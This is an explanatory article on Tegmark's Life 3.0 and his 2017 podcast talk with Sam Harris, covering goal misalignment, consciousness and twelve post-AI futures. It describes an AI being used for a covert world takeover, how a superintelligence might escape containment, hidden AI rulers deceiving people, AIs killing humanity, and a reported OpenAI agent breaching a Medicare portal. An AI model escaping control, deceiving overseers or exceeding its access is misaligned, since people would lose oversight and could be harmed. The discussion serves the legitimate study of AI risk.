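# Max Tegmark on Sam Harris's podcast (2017): Life 3.0 and the futures that could follow superintelligent AI

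## What did Tegmark and Harris discuss in the 2017 episode?

On 29 August 2017 the American writer Sam Harris released episode 94 of his podcast, then called Waking Up and now Making Sense. In it, he and the physicist Max Tegmark discussed artificial intelligence (AI) and what may happen to humanity once machines are more intelligent than people. The episode is titled "The Future of Intelligence" in a listener's summary from September 2017, *Notes*, and *Frontiers of Intelligence* (2017) in the podcast directory Metacast. Metacast lists the full version at 1 hour 25 minutes, and the free version stops after 37 minutes.

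Tegmark is a professor of physics at MIT who spent much of his career on cosmology before turning to the physics of intelligence, in both brains and machines. In the spring of 2014, he and four others founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technology.

Harris has a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA, and his books include *The End of Faith* and *Waking Up*. He attended the institute's conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. That September he interviewed Tegmark on the podcast in *The Multiverse & You (& You & You & You…)* (2015), which covered AI risk as well as cosmology. A year later he gave a TED talk on losing control of AI. By the 2017 episode, he and Tegmark largely agreed about the danger.

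The occasion for the episode was Tegmark's new book, *Life 3.0*. The book divides expert opinion on advanced AI into three camps (Tegmark, 2017). Techno-skeptics think advanced AI is centuries away. Digital utopians expect it this century and welcome it. The beneficial-AI movement, to which Tegmark belongs, also thinks it is likely this century but holds that a good outcome will take hard work.

The episode's official summary lists what intelligence is, the dangers of AI that surpasses people, a definition of life that leaves biology out, the idea that a mind does not depend on the material it runs on, and the ways consciousness does and does not matter (Making Sense, 2017). The listener's notes cover much the same ground in more detail. *Making Sense* (Harris, 2020), a book of conversations from the podcast, ends with a chapter with Tegmark called "Our Future". The chapter is not a verbatim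 transcript, as the printed conversations contain "many small amendments and clarifications" (Publishers Weekly, review of *Making Sense*). Tegmark also speaks in a compilation on AI (Making Sense, 2022), but its description does not identify the source episode, which could be the one from 2015.

Neither the official summary nor the listener's notes mention the Omega Team story that opens the book, or the twelve long-run futures in its fifth chapter. The story and the futures are therefore best treated as part of the book, not the conversation.

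The notes are brief and don't explain the reasoning behind them. Readers can find that in the book or in *Transcript* (Davey, 2017), an interview with Tegmark published for the Future of Life Institute on the day the episode came out.

### Life without biology

Life 3.0 defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. This definition doesn't require life to be made of cells, since that would exclude intelligent machines, and possibly extraterrestrials, by definition. On this account, life replicates information. When a bacterium copies its DNA, it creates no new atoms but arranges another set of atoms in the same pattern. Tegmark borrows terms from computing, calling an organism's information its software and its body its hardware.

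This broad definition lets Tegmark place bacteria, people and future AI on a single scale, based on how much of themselves they can redesign. It doesn't prove anything about machines, since even a computer virus arguably meets it already.

Bacteria are Life 1.0. Many have a sensor for the sugar in the liquid around them and swim with rotating filaments called flagella. A single rule can link the two: if there is less sugar than a couple of seconds ago, reverse the flagella to change direction. This rule evolved over many generations and is encoded in the bacterium's DNA, along with the plans for the sensor and the flagella, so no bacterium learns it.

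Tegmark calls human beings Life 2.0 because they learn most of their behaviour, although their bodies are still the product of evolution. He argues that the genome is far too small to hold what an adult knows. Human DNA stores about a gigabyte, while the connections between the neurons of an adult brain store roughly 100 terabytes, a hundred thousand times as much. Learning is also faster than evolution. A girl who discovers that she has a peanut allergy starts avoiding peanuts at once, while bacteria repeatedly exposed to an antibiotic need generations to evolve resistance.

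Life 3.0 would be able to redesign its hardware too, and in 2017 Tegmark wrote that no such life yet existed on Earth. An AI that could rewrite its own program and build better machines to run it on would qualify. He admits that the borders between the stages are fuzzy. Mice might rate 1.1, since they learn but pass little of it on, and people with pacemakers and artificial knees might rate 2.1. The three stages certainly came up on air, since the *Notes* set them out with flagella, humans and AI machines as the examples.

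### Why a machine could be more intelligent than a person

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. Because goals vary, no single number such as an IQ can capture it. A program that plays only chess cannot be sensibly ranked against one that plays only Go. A third program is more intelligent than both if it does at least as well as they do at every goal and better at one or more.

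This clarifies the contrast between narrow and general intelligence, which the two men also discussed. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had narrow intelligence and could not have beaten a four-year-old at tic-tac-toe. A healthy child, given time, can get fairly good at any game, language or trade. Life 3.0 defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond the human level.

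According to the listener's notes, once the best narrow abilities are combined in one system with a minimum of generality, that system will probably surpass people. The likely reasoning is that computers already calculate and remember far better than anyone, so a machine that kept those advantages and matched humans at everything else would be ahead from the start. AI would therefore probably stay at "human level" only briefly, if at all. How much further ahead it would get depends on whether machines that design better machines set off an intelligence explosion.

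All of this assumes that intelligence can exist outside a brain. Tegmark thinks it can because of substrate independence, the claim that intelligence depends on the pattern of information processing and not on the material that carries it out. The book starts its argument with memory. A ball on a hilly surface with sixteen valleys can store any number from 1 to 16, depending on which valley it rests in, and it will stay there unless something jolts it hard. Four simpler devices with two resting places each store the same amount, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 is also 16. It doesn't matter what the devices are made of. When someone emails a document to a friend who prints it, the same information passes through magnetised spots on a disk, electric charges, radio waves, laser pulses and finally ink.

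Computation works in the same way. A computation turns one memory state into another according to a rule. One such rule, NAND, takes two bits and returns 0 if both are 1, and otherwise returns 1. An engineer can build a NAND device from an electromagnet and some switches, or from two transistors. Enough of these devices wired together can carry out any computation. Alan Turing proved that every computer above a modest threshold can do what any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

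The argument is that a brain is matter that computes, and other matter could do the same computation. No law of physics makes the human brain the best computer that matter can form, so a machine more intelligent than any person is physically possible. Tegmark and Harris covered this too. According to the notes, people are intelligent because of how their hardware is arranged, not because of its building blocks. The notes also record the view that the hardware for human-level intelligence probably exists already and only the software is missing. Such software need not copy the brain, just as an aeroplane does not copy a bird.

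This is a strong argument that human-level AGI is possible. To reject it, someone would have to explain what the brain does that isn't computation, or why only living tissue could do it. But the argument doesn't show when AGI might arrive, and the experts Tegmark consulted disagreed widely about that. The median guess among AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference was 2055. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100 per cent sure it would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime, and said no when Tegmark asked if he meant 99.

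### Competence with the wrong goals

Tegmark thinks films about dangerous AI are usually wrong to make malice the problem. Intelligence as he defines it can serve any goal, so a superintelligence would be extremely good at achieving whatever goals it had, and people would be in trouble if those conflicted with their own. He compares this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who finds an anthill in the area to be flooded. That person doesn't hate ants, but the dam goes ahead and the ants drown. Harris had made the same comparison in his TED talk, as Davey (2016) reported at the time in *Sam Harris TED Talk*.

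A machine can have a goal without having desires in any rich sense. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that the simplest way to explain its path is that it is trying to hit something. A goal of this kind is enough for goal misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what people want.

In an example from the conversation, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. A car that took this literally would minimize travel time and consider nothing else. It would run red lights, take bends at the limit of its tyres even if that made the passenger sick, and refuse to brake for a pedestrian who would probably jump clear. None of this violates the instruction. A human taxi driver would understand without being told that the passenger also wants the trip to be legal, safe, and comfortable enough that nobody gets sick. In the notes, the listener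 calls these requirements unwritten constraints.

One can try to list everything the car must not do, but a car told to obey the speed limit may still cut through a schoolyard. It can sacrifice anything the list leaves out to save a few seconds. Greater ability makes this worse, because a more capable driver finds more of these shortcuts. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark tells an old version of the same story, in which King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and his dinner turns to gold too.

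Sometimes a single rule does suffice. In the interview that Davey published, Tegmark brings up Andreas Lubitz, the suicidal Germanwings pilot who set his autopilot to fly an airliner into the Alps. The mountains were in the plane's own map database, and a few lines of code could have barred the autopilot from descending below them. He calls this sort of thing "baby ethics". It works because nearly everyone agrees on the rule and a programmer can state it in advance, which is just what the airport case lacks. (The Lubitz case is also a reminder that malice has not left the picture. Tegmark doubts that machines will be malicious; he has no such doubts about some of their users.)

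For more advanced systems, he breaks the problem into three parts. A machine has to learn what people want, adopt those wants as its own goals, and keep them as it grows more intelligent. Children manage the first two imperfectly and often fail at the third, as when they lose interest in Lego. People also don't agree on whose goals the machine should have. The airport example mainly illustrates the first part and is now dated, because a current language model can easily infer that a hurried passenger wants to arrive alive. But a system can understand what people want without making that its aim, so adopting and keeping human goals remain separate problems.

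### Consciousness, irrelevant and then decisive

The official summary speaks of both the relevance and the irrelevance of consciousness, and Tegmark does hold both views, about different questions.

Tegmark thinks consciousness is irrelevant to whether a machine is dangerous. By consciousness he means subjective experience, such as what it feels like to see red or to drive down a road. Being hit by a driverless car does the same harm whether or not the car feels anything, and a heat-seeking missile is no less dangerous to the person it is chasing because it has no inner life. Only the machine's behaviour matters. This seems right as long as the behaviour is known. If experience changed how a system behaves, it would matter to safety, but only through that behaviour.

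If humanity died out and left behind machines that shared its values, explored the galaxy and did things people never could, one might be proud of them, as of one's children. But Tegmark says in the same interview that if these machines were zombies, in the philosopher's sense of beings that act as if they had experiences but have none, it would be "as if our whole universe had died". He argues that galaxies are beautiful because someone is there to find them so, and that without any experience the cosmos is a waste of space.

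Tegmark's concern with machine consciousness separates him from the digital utopians more sharply than the question of safety does. The book recounts an evening in 2015 with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who argued that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and would almost certainly turn out well if people left it free. Page also dismissed the question of whether machines would be conscious as a red herring. Tegmark can accept that the question is irrelevant for missiles, but not for machines that would be humanity's heirs, because everything he values in such a future depends on the answer. The question also matters in nearer cases, since the owner of a helpful household robot would want to know whether switching it off at night harms anyone.

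Whether a machine could be conscious depends on whether consciousness, like intelligence, is substrate independent. In the best-known objection, the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer simulation of a mind need not be a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. In his view, brains produce experience through their particular biology, as stomachs digest food through theirs.

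Tegmark answers that a person is an arrangement of quarks and other particles, with no "secret sauce" added, so experience must have something to do with the elaborate patterns in which they move. The listener's notes include a related point from the conversation, that people feel like the same person they were as children even though their bodies are completely different.

The reply succeeds for intelligence. When a computer works out a chess move or multiplies two numbers, the result is a real move or the real product, so nothing corresponds to the missing rain. The reply is weaker for experience, because Searle also believed that brains are only matter. He and Tegmark disagree about whether the pattern that counts is the abstract computation or the biological process that happens to carry it out, and physics alone does not settle that. The ageing body doesn't settle it either, since the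 replacement atoms are of the same kinds and take part in the same chemistry. Tegmark considers the question open, thinks experiments can make progress on it, and wants an answer before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### What they hoped for

The listener's notes open with a complaint that people always dwell on the downsides. Much of the discussion that followed was practical. Safety research has to advance alongside AI research, including work on computers that nobody can hack, stable systems, containment during development, and programs that can explain their decisions in terms a person understands. In the interview, Tegmark argues for starting with these modest problems because people who cannot build a laptop that does what they want have little hope of building a superintelligence that does. He advises his children to go into fields that computers are bad at, or where customers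 will pay extra for a human being.

The notes list the benefits of AI as safety, medicine and justice. Of the three, AI has achieved the most in medicine as of late 2026. It helps radiologists read scans, though drugs designed with it are still in clinical trials.

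## How does one company's AI take over the world in Tegmark's opening story?

*Life 3.0* begins with a short story, "The Tale of the Omega Team", which Nautilus also published in a slightly cut version as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). In the story, a secret group inside a technology company builds an AI called Prometheus and uses it over several years to take control of the world. Hardly anyone outside the group learns what Prometheus can do.

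The company's other employees think the Omegas are decades away from their goal, and the Omegas encourage this belief. Their chief executive chose them for idealism as well as talent, and has warned them that powerful governments would do almost anything to steal the code. They go ahead for much the same reason many physicists joined the Manhattan Project. They are convinced that if they don't, someone less idealistic will get there first.

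### An AI that programs AI

At first Prometheus is far worse than people at many things, including social skills. The Omegas have concentrated on making it good at programming AI systems, because they accept an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The Omegas think a machine only needs to be good enough at making AI, because it will then soon be able to teach itself everything else.

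The Omegas launch Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. It programs slightly worse than they do but vastly faster, and by ten it has produced version 2.0, which is still below human level. Version 5.0 starts at two in the afternoon and far exceeds the Omegas' performance targets. By nightfall they have version 10.0. The first redesign takes an hour and the next three average eighty minutes, so new versions don't arrive any faster in the first few hours. The acceleration the Omegas notice must come from larger gains per version.

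Good's argument makes it plausible that each improvement could lead to further improvement, but it doesn't establish how fast this would happen. Each redesign produces a better designer but also uses up some of the easier improvements. If the remaining ones get harder faster than the designer gets better, progress slows. The story assumes that this doesn't happen.

### The first millions, and what limits them

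The Omegas first make money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks such as transcribing audio or classifying images. Prometheus can do about half of the task types acceptably, and for each one it writes a small program that can do only that type. The Omegas run these programs on computers rented from Amazon and collect the pay through thousands of accounts under invented names. They earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on computing, and customers pay after about eight hours, so their money doubles in that time.

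Nautilus gives this as 9 per cent an hour, which is correct, because money growing at that rate roughly doubles in eight hours. Three doublings a day make it grow eightfold. At that rate, $1 million would become $134 trillion in nine days, more than the whole world produces in a year, so the growth has to stop. In the story it stops at about $1 million a day, when MTurk is running out of tasks and higher earnings would attract attention.

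The Omegas then look for a bigger market. They reject the stock market, partly because of new regulations and partly, in the full version, because trading on hacked inside information might get them noticed. Computer games look better. They expect Prometheus to make a hit in one day with $1 million of computing, and they imagine it bringing in $250 million in a week. That would roughly double their money every day for eight days. The growth rate, just under 3 per cent an hour, is a third of the MTurk rate, but the games market is so large that they could earn $10 billion without saturating it.

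A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks them out of it. They don't know how Prometheus's goals will change as it improves itself, so they rely on containment. The main system has no internet connection and can only send messages and documents to a computer that the Omegas control. The MTurk programs run inside a simulated computer that receives, say, one audio file and returns one transcript, and the Omegas erase its memory after each job. Games can't run under such restrictions because they need full use of the player's hardware. The same problem rules out most other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

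That leaves products that are digital and easy for the Omegas to understand, so they start a media company. On Sunday night they watch Prometheus's first film, an animated comedy that used up most of the day's $1 million. The following Friday they launch a website with three series, charging 49 cents an episode after a free first one. A network of shell companies claims to buy the material from studios in places such as Yakutsk, which few journalists are likely to visit. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three, so it doubles roughly every eighteen days, whereas the MTurk money had doubled every eight hours. Growth is now limited by how fast the company can win viewers without revealing its secret.

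### From wealth to world government

The Omegas next turn to technology. Prometheus has found ways to build much better computers, but the Omegas won't let it control robotic factories. Instead, they hire scientists and engineers in several places and send them reports that Prometheus has written, pretending the reports come from colleagues at the other sites. Within two years they have the world's best computer hardware, which they keep for Prometheus.

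The Omegas sell other inventions through start-ups whose ownership their lawyers conceal. One sells a battery that stores twice as much energy as existing laptop batteries in half the mass. Robotics companies gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other industries. The Omegas' companies spend much of their profit on community projects, often hiring the people who lost their jobs, and donate generously to local politicians. This makes them popular in places where they might have met resistance.

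Within a year of the launch, the media company has added free news channels that carry no advertising and lose money on purpose, so ordinary competitors can't afford to match them. In divided countries, the Omegas run a separate channel for each political faction, and the channels appear to have different owners. At first these channels focus on earning trust through good local reporting and investigations of real scandals. About two years after Prometheus's launch, the Omegas begin to persuade. Their programmes calm old conflicts and build support for smaller nuclear arsenals, and their free online courses lead people from one convincing video to the next.

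A political programme with seven slogans soon gains support around the world: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. The middle five weaken states. Democracy helps the Omegas because they can influence voters, and socially responsible companies take over services that governments used to provide.

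Parties that adopt the slogans win one election after another, with candidates Prometheus has selected. Most voters feel that their lives are improving, and this costs the Omegas surprisingly little. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4 per cent of the world's income, so another 4 per cent would double their income.

Finally, a group of companies sets up the Humanitarian Alliance, a charity that pays for education, health care and other projects worldwide and employs the people it helps. Many of them become more loyal to it than to their own governments. As tax cuts shrink national budgets, the Alliance comes to outspend all governments combined and in practice becomes a world government. A few dictators resist violently, and coups or uprisings remove them.

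### A takeover by people

Prometheus never escapes in this story. The Omegas rule the world, and the story ends without revealing what they plan to do with it. Tegmark writes in chapter 4 that he doesn't know their plans either.

Tegmark then asks what would happen if their chief executive secretly had aims like Hitler's or Stalin's, or if power corrupted good intentions. Prometheus could read every message and follow almost everyone's movements. Human police officers sometimes refuse an order to kill members of a particular group, but an automated force would carry it out. He thinks such a state would be virtually impossible to overthrow.

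An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted would make this kind of takeover easier, so the danger doesn't depend on the AI having misaligned goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, therefore lists human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence separately from takeover by the AI itself. Research that keeps an AI obedient reduces the risk of the AI taking over, but someone also has to decide whom it should obey.

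### Why containment is hard, and a moral question

Tegmark doubts that the Omegas could keep Prometheus contained. He asks readers to imagine that a disease has killed everyone else over the age of five, and that a group of kindergartners has locked them in a cell and told them to help humanity flourish. The children reject any suggestion that might let the prisoner out, and they can't follow written instructions until they are taught to read. An adult who wanted to help them would still try to escape, because the work would go faster outside. A superintelligence with a benevolent goal could have the same reason to escape, and because it would be more intelligent than its keepers, it might find a way out that they hadn't thought of.

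The listener's *Notes* on the 2017 episode record, without giving reasons, that containment is both a technical and a moral issue and is much harder than people think. Summify's *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, an automatically generated summary of Harris's 2022 compilation, mentions the comparison to a prison run by five-year-olds, so Harris and his listeners knew it by 2022 at the latest.

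If the machine has experiences, keeping it locked up and at work may wrong it, which is a central objection to the "enslaved god" future in the book's fifth chapter. In the interview that Davey published, Tegmark imagines a household robot with a button that switches off its consciousness, so that its owner needn't feel guilty about giving it boring chores. Containment can also harm people, because the Omegas' precautions add years to a project that is curing diseases and reducing poverty, and some people would presumably die waiting.

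Even a secure box that stopped Prometheus from copying itself onto the internet would not be enough. The Omegas also act on its advice about whom to bribe, which inventions to build and which candidates to support, and they often can't judge that advice for themselves. If Prometheus's goals differed from theirs, its advice could do a great deal of harm.

In July 2017 Publishers Weekly objected that Tegmark's call for strong controls on AI "sits awkwardly" beside his admission that controlling a superintelligence would be almost impossible. The two positions are compatible if the controls come first. It may be possible to give a machine suitable goals before it becomes superintelligent, even if there is no hope of containing it once it is superintelligent and wants to get out. Tegmark argues in Davey's transcript that if people need the answers in thirty years, finding them may take all thirty,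 so the difficulty is a reason to start early. If the problem has no solution, it would be sensible not to build a superintelligence at all, and in the interview Tegmark treats whether to build one as an open question.

### One team, far ahead of everyone

In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued in detail that the story is implausible. "Foom" is a nickname for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson thinks the story depends on a simple, undiscovered method that makes a computer better at thinking in general, so that it can then learn any particular skill with little data or hardware. He objects that people don't learn this way, since students mostly acquire specific skills and often can't apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. He also argues that technology has tended to advance gradually, with leading teams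 only modestly ahead of their rivals, whereas nobody else in the story is close to the Omegas.

By late 2026 there is some mixed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) covers a report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

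The following month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). He meant AI that helps build its successors, which is much less than Prometheus does alone. The measured trend is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but the two need not conflict. AI could be doing a lot of the work while overall progress stays steady, if the work is also getting harder.

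The clearest sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case the company's own code. The evaluator METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. AI's help with research could explain the acceleration, but so could better ideas from people, and it's impossible to separate the two using the loss figures alone. Even this acceleration has taken months, while Prometheus goes from subhuman to extraordinary in an afternoon.

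The evidence on secrecy favours Hanson more clearly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete closely, and the best open Chinese models are only some months behind. The leading laboratories have stronger models they haven't released, but a lead of months would not cover the years the Omegas need.

Competition has also made isolation less attractive. Prometheus learns from a stored copy of the web, whereas companies now sell agents that work online. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts that a user connects (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, Fortune, December 2026). In June 2026 another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't find out until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The Omegas can give up the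 games market for safety because nobody is about to overtake them, but a real company that did the same might lose its customers to a less careful one.

Tegmark doesn't claim his story is likely. He writes that the fastest scenarios are among the most valuable to study because people need to understand them well enough to take precautions, unless they can show that such scenarios are extremely unlikely. The same chapter also considers slower change with several competing powers. In the interview he compares preparing for advanced AI to home insurance, which people buy even though the chance of a fire is below 1 per cent. This is a good reason to think about the Omegas, but it doesn't answer Hanson, who complains that the book offers little more than Tegmark's suspicion that a simple design for a superhuman mind exists. Precautions also need to fit the danger, since rules against a secret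 project would do little about several companies racing in public.

### Is the story politically thin?

Dan Falk, in Undark's *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, found the book more grounded than Tegmark's previous one, on parallel universes, and did not call the Omega story implausible. Leonardo Impett was much less impressed. In New Left Review, he called the story an "Asimov-esque tale" and complained that the book discusses the Milky Way more than how machine-learning systems work, let alone their role in global capitalism.

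Impett also thought many researchers would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. That objection now looks weak for the story's early steps, since models trained largely on text and images write most of the code at leading laboratories. It is stronger for factory work and other physical skills.

The complaint about politics is harder to dismiss, because the Omegas meet remarkably little organised opposition. No regulator traces who owns the companies, and no court breaks them up. The losers are too divided and confused to act together, which the story attributes to the speed of change and, perhaps, to Prometheus's planning. The story does contain a fairly definite theory of power, in which the Omegas win by providing services, news and income more cheaply than anyone else, until people no longer depend on the state. Yuval Noah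 Harari, reviewing the book for the Guardian, credited it with "a political and philosophical map" of the AI revolution.

Tegmark recognises part of the problem in chapter 4, where he says it would be hard to hide such a large project from state surveillance. He describes another version in which armed federal agents raid the company, arrest the Omegas and take Prometheus for the government. The raiders might also be impostors working for a foreign state or a competitor.

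## What twelve futures does Tegmark describe after advanced AI?

The Omega story stops once the team controls the world. Chapter 5 of *Life 3.0*, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years", describes twelve futures, and four of them could follow directly from that point. The Omegas might hand power to Prometheus, which could then rule openly or in hiding. They might keep it locked up for good, or destroy it after using it to abolish modern technology.

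The futures differ in whether superintelligence exists, who is in control, and what happens to people. In the zookeeper future, people are alive and safe but unhappy. The last human generation in the descendants future is very happy but has no human successors. Tegmark also asks readers whether they want AIs to be conscious, life to spread into space, and civilization to have a purpose they sympathise with. Conn (2017) summarised all twelve futures for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* the day before the podcast episode came out.

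| Future | What happens | Who controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | No central ruler; the AIs are the most powerful owners | Lasts only while the machines respect human property |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI runs society by strict rules that most people welcome | The AI | People cannot change the rules, and life may feel pointless |
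| Egalitarian utopia | People share goods freely and receive a guaranteed income; no superintelligence exists | Humans | Further progress may create superintelligence |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence acts only to prevent another one | Humans, within that limit | Progress stops, and other disasters remain possible |
| Protector god | A hidden AI quietly improves people's lives | The AI, though people feel in control | It allows some avoidable suffering so that it can stay hidden |
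| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions | The AI's human owners | Misuse, escape, and possible cruelty to the AI |
| Conquerors | AI kills everyone | The AI | Humanity ends, perhaps for a trivial goal |
| Descendants | AIs replace people gently, as their heirs | The AIs | Nobody can check that the heirs keep human values |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people as curiosities | The AI | Human welfare matters only as far as it suits the keeper |
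| 1984 | A surveillance state bans research towards superintelligence | A human bureaucracy | Permanent oppression |
| Reversion | People return to simple farming | Humans, once the machines are gone | Mass killing at the start, and no defence against natural disasters |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out before building superintelligence | Nobody | Extinction with no successor |

Superintelligence never exists in the egalitarian utopia, 1984 or self-destruction scenarios. The chapter's summary also presents reversion as a way of preventing superintelligence, but in the story Prometheus takes over first and its robots do the dismantling.

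### Living off land in the libertarian utopia

In this future, the Earth has three kinds of zone. Superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones, which contain factories and computers but no biological life. In the mixed zones, people live among robots, cyborgs (people with machine parts) and uploads (human minds running as software). The human-only zones exclude enhanced people and machines with general intelligence at or above the human level. The only law protects private property, and it covers every intelligent being.

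Machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, so nobody can earn much by working. Land is the only thing people own that the machines want to buy, and demand from extremely rich machines makes it extremely expensive in the mixed zones. Most human landowners sell a small part of theirs to an AI that pays them and their descendants a basic income for ever, so they never need to work again. Residents of the human-only zones have agreed not to sell any land to machines. They have their own separate economy, a little like the Amish, and are still better off than most people today.

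The family is less secure than it seems, because it has only a promise of payment for its hectare from a far more powerful buyer. The machines would presumably like the other nine hectares too. Human trading partners usually keep their agreements because they need each other or because a court can make them. These machines don't need human labour, and no human court could force them to pay. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has suggested that AIs will respect people for having created them. Tegmark replies that a machine may not feel gratitude, and that people show little of it to their own creator, since they use birth control even though their DNA shaped them to reproduce.

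The machines might have a selfish reason to respect people's property, since they rely on property rights in dealing with each other. But they could uphold those rights among themselves and deny them to people, much as European settlers honored one another's land titles while taking land from the people already living there.

The machines could also get the land legally. A superintelligence would be very persuasive, and even a committed opponent of machines might sell to save a sick child. Residents of a human-only zone might campaign to lift the ban on sales for the same reason. Birth rates could fall anyway among people who are educated, busy and well entertained, and Tegmark thinks this alone could end humanity within a few millennia.

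People who own no land have nothing to sell, and Tegmark accepts that some might live in squalor or servitude. He mentions Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), in which unemployed Americans live in cramped housing run by robots, with contraceptives in the water. Uploads could suffer even more, because someone could legally torture a copy of an enemy's mind.

### Sectors and rules under a benevolent dictator

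A single superintelligence governs this world, and its goal is to work out what human flourishing requires and provide it. Its makers avoided having it simply maximize reported happiness, which it could do by putting everyone on a morphine drip. It has ended poverty and disease, and nobody has to work. Everyone wears a bracelet that lets the AI watch, sedate, punish or kill them.

The AI has divided the Earth into sectors because people want different lives. Someone might spend a week in the knowledge sector learning physics the AI has discovered, then go to the hedonistic sector for the weekend, where the drugs have no side effects. After that, they might rest on a beach in the wildlife sector. Each pious sector enforces the rules of one religion. People in the traditional sector live off the land without fear of famine.

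Everywhere, people are banned from harming one another, making weapons or trying to build a rival superintelligence. Most sectors add their own rules, though one libertarian sector has none. If two women fall in love in a sector where the penalty for homosexuality is prison, the AI lets them choose between prison and leaving for good, which means losing any friends who stay behind. The AI carries out the punishment itself, because a person who punished someone would break the worldwide ban on harm. It also teaches all children that they are free to move to other sectors.

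Tegmark concludes that anyone who suffers in this world does so by choice. His example makes that hard to accept, since both options hurt the two women and they may not have chosen to live in that sector. Moving to another sector doesn't free anyone from the AI either, because the AI rules them all.

People who lack nothing could still object. Some want more children than the AI allows, gun enthusiasts resent the ban on weapons, and some scientists want to build their own superintelligence. Others are outraged by what goes on elsewhere and worry that their children will move there. Those who want a say in how society works keep quiet because they know that challenging the AI would be suicidal.

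Many also find their lives pleasant but meaningless. There is little point in doing research when the AI already has the answer. Tegmark compares them to a character in a Julian Barnes story who gets everything he wants in heaven, grows bored after a very long time and asks to stop existing. The AI can reduce this problem by withholding some discoveries from people who want to make them themselves, although these people know it is a game. It has no similar remedy for people who want to govern themselves, because it would have to give up power.

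### Keeping people in charge

The egalitarian utopia, also based on *Manna*, has no superintelligence to obey. Robots make whatever people ask for, using free designs and recycled materials. Land remains scarce, so everyone gets the same monthly income for rent and goods, which stops anyone from taking too much. People still invent things, out of curiosity or to earn their peers' respect.

If the robots are conscious, this society depends on slavery. It also seems unlikely to last, because nothing explains why such an advanced society hasn't built a superintelligence. Its members already connect their brains to a network called Vertebrane, and some spend almost their whole lives in virtual reality. Uploading those people would be a natural next step, and it would remove the limits a biological brain places on intelligence.

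A gatekeeper would stop people from creating superintelligence. The physicist Anthony Aguirre suggested the idea to Tegmark. The gatekeeper would begin by spreading the view that people should avoid superintelligence. If researchers went ahead anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories. It would not interfere in anything else, even a war that killed everyone. If reaching other stars requires superintelligence, humanity might never leave the Solar System.

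A protector god would do more, and might have given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s or prevented an accidental nuclear war in a way that looked like luck. To stay hidden, it would have to let some disasters happen, as British codebreakers in the Second World War let some German submarine attacks go ahead to avoid revealing what they knew. It would also have to withhold any technology that people couldn't plausibly have invented. People would feel in control but wouldn't be, which should trouble anyone who wants actual self-government.

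In the enslaved god scenario, at least some people are in control, provided that containment works. If rival groups each have such an AI, the group that thinks its AI is stronger may attack first, and the weaker side may loosen its AI's restraints to avoid losing. Even a single well-meaning group would need a government that could keep good aims for thousands of years and still adapt. Tegmark notes that the Catholic Church is the only organisation that has survived for two millennia. Its critics accuse it both of changing too little and of losing its way.

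To avoid wronging the captive AI, its makers could try to build one that enjoys its work or has no experiences at all. Tegmark considers an AI without experiences risky, because if it escaped and wiped out humanity, there might be no conscious beings left anywhere.

### When machines replace people or keep them

To explain why people might not see an AI conqueror coming, Tegmark imagines elephants 100,000 years ago discussing whether humans would ever kill them all. The elephants couldn't have guessed that humans would want ivory for ornaments or invent guns. Humans have since driven eight of the eleven elephant species extinct. An AI might likewise kill people for reasons they couldn't understand, or for simple ones, such as the danger posed by humanity's thousands of hydrogen bombs.

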